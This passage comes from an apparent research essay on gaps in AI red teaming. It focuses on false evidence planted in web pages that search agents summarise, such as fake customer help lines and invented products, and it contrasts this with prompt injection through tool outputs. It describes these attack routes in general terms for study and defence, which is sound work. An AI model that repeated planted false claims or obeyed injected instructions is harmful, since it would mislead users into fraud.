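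To preserve such a failure, a tester has to save the search results along with the prompt. Baek and colleagues note that the same model and prompt can behave differently when an agent's memory or tool responses change, so testers should record those too. Ahmad and colleagues had already expected that documentation would need to change as models began to use tools. It has changed, and benchmarks such as AgentDojo now include the hostile tool output in each test. The focus on prompts therefore explains why early red teaming emphasized users better than it explains why false evidence is neglected now, because a saved web page can contain a false claim as easily as an instruction.

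It may matter more that false evidence often exposes no obvious fault in the model. A model that obeys a stranger's order to forward someone's email has plainly done something wrong, but a model that repeats what three websites say has done roughly what its developer built it to do. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook what emerges when models, users and environments interact. They want red teams to examine a system at seven stages, from its conception to its retirement. One of their questions for the design stage is how someone could corrupt or manipulate the data flow, and for a search assistant, planted pages are an obvious answer.

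Their paper is an argument, not a survey of what companies do. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar criticism with counts from a review of published research. In 69 papers on traditional cybersecurity red teams, no team exploited an AI component. In 99 papers on AI red teams, every team did, but none reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. Private practice may differ from what is published.

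Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two communities should merge, because attackers look for the weakest point in a system and don't care whether it is the AI. They also note that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its components is safe on its own. Rivlin's case comes close to this, since a fraud resulted even though each part worked more or less as intended. A forum published a user's post, a search engine found pages that matched a query, and a model summarised them.

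Merging the two kinds of red team would probably help, but it might not be enough. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity teams focus mainly on harm to organisations, but the victims in Dark Sourcery were the organisations' customers. A traditional red team working for the cruise line could have tested every computer the company owned without finding the fake help line.

Threat modelling may be the more useful practice to borrow. Sinha and colleagues recommend profiling real attackers from evidence about their goals, resources and methods, then testing what those attackers are most likely to do. They criticise AI red teams for often leaving the threat model implicit and for pursuing small gains in attack success rate. A team that started from known criminals instead of from the model would soon think to test fake support lines, because they are cheap to set up and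 scammers already use them.

Divided responsibility is another plausible cause. The model team can argue that the search engine should not have returned a forged page, while the search team can reply that the page was only one of several results and the model presented it as fact. In products that buy search results from another company, the two teams work for different employers. There is little public evidence about how AI companies divide this work, so this explanation rests mostly on how they treat reports from outsiders, which don't seem to fit clearly within any one programme.

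Divided responsibility also makes it harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw. In cybersecurity's coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a flaw and the owner of the system agree on how to report it, fix it and publish it. For a fake help line, the finder might have to contact the website hosting the post, the search engine, several chatbot companies and the brand. Even when the flaw is in a model, telling one company can leave it unfixed at another. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness.

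There is usually no patch for false evidence. A search engine can remove one forged page, but the next one will have different wording and a different address. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating AI weaknesses of this kind as a class and recording each specific attack as an instance. For example, "the assistant gives out unverified contact details" could be a class, and each fake help line an instance. A company could then measure whether the class was becoming rarer, even if it never disappeared.

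The last proposed cause is that testers cannot always agree on what is true. This problem doesn't arise when they test planted instructions, since no honest web page needs to order an agent to send money to a stranger. An automated attacker like the one OpenAI trained also needs a signal of success, and software can easily check whether an email was sent. When the attack uses false evidence, someone has to decide whether the agent's answer is wrong, which is hard when it concerns a disputed political claim or a new medical treatment.

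Disagreement about what is true may explain why testers avoid politics, but it is a poor reason to leave out fraud. Much of this class involves no such disagreement. Testers can check whether a phone number belongs to a cruise line, and they know that a product they invented doesn't exist. SearchGEO and SafeSearch both measure false evidence without settling any controversy.

### Whether other work fills the gap

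Defenders of current practice can reply that other people already check for false answers, through work such as factuality tests, misinformation audits and routine efforts to keep search results clean, even if nobody calls it red teaming.

Factuality tests are useful for measuring ordinary errors. They compare a model's answer, A(q, e), with known facts, but they normally don't replace the environment e with an altered version, e′. SearchGEO shows how much this can miss, since no model recommended an invented product until the researchers planted pages.

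Testers can turn a factuality test into an environment test by adding false passages to the material the model reads. When Zhan and colleagues did this with fact-checking, the error rate rose steeply. The questions, reference answers and scoring methods already exist for many subjects, so this may be one of the easier ways to close the gap in red teaming.

Misinformation audits come closer to the missing kind of test. NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues each questioned real products while planted articles were on the live web, so their audits, unlike most benchmarks, covered every step from publication to answer. Netcraft and Podqi did something similar for phishing pages and fake shops.

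An audit's main weakness is that the auditor must already know what to look for. NewsGuard started from false claims it had identified and Netcraft from a list of brands, so neither would have found a fake shuttle desk for a cruise line unless someone had thought to ask about it. An audit also finds an attack only after the planted material is online, when it may already have harmed someone. It often can't identify what caused a false answer, as with those in the study by Alyukov and colleagues that had no link to the Pravda network.

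Search-quality work has by far the largest reach, because a search engine's ranking and spam filters apply to every query. It acts on placement, the step that most benchmarks skip. Platforms do similar work on recommenders by looking for fake accounts, as TikTok did before and after the Romanian vote, and academics have studied shilling attacks for well over a decade. The people who test recommenders against manipulation mostly work in different teams and publish in different places from those who test language models, so the complaint that red teaming neglects recommenders is partly about what gets called red teaming. Outsiders still have few ways to judge how well the platforms' own efforts work.

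The reply is weaker for search agents, because search engines developed their defences to protect people who read a list of links. Moving a forged page from first place to fifth protects most human readers, who rarely read that far. It gives much less protection to an agent that reads the top five results together, which fits SearchGEO's finding that the position of planted pages hardly mattered.
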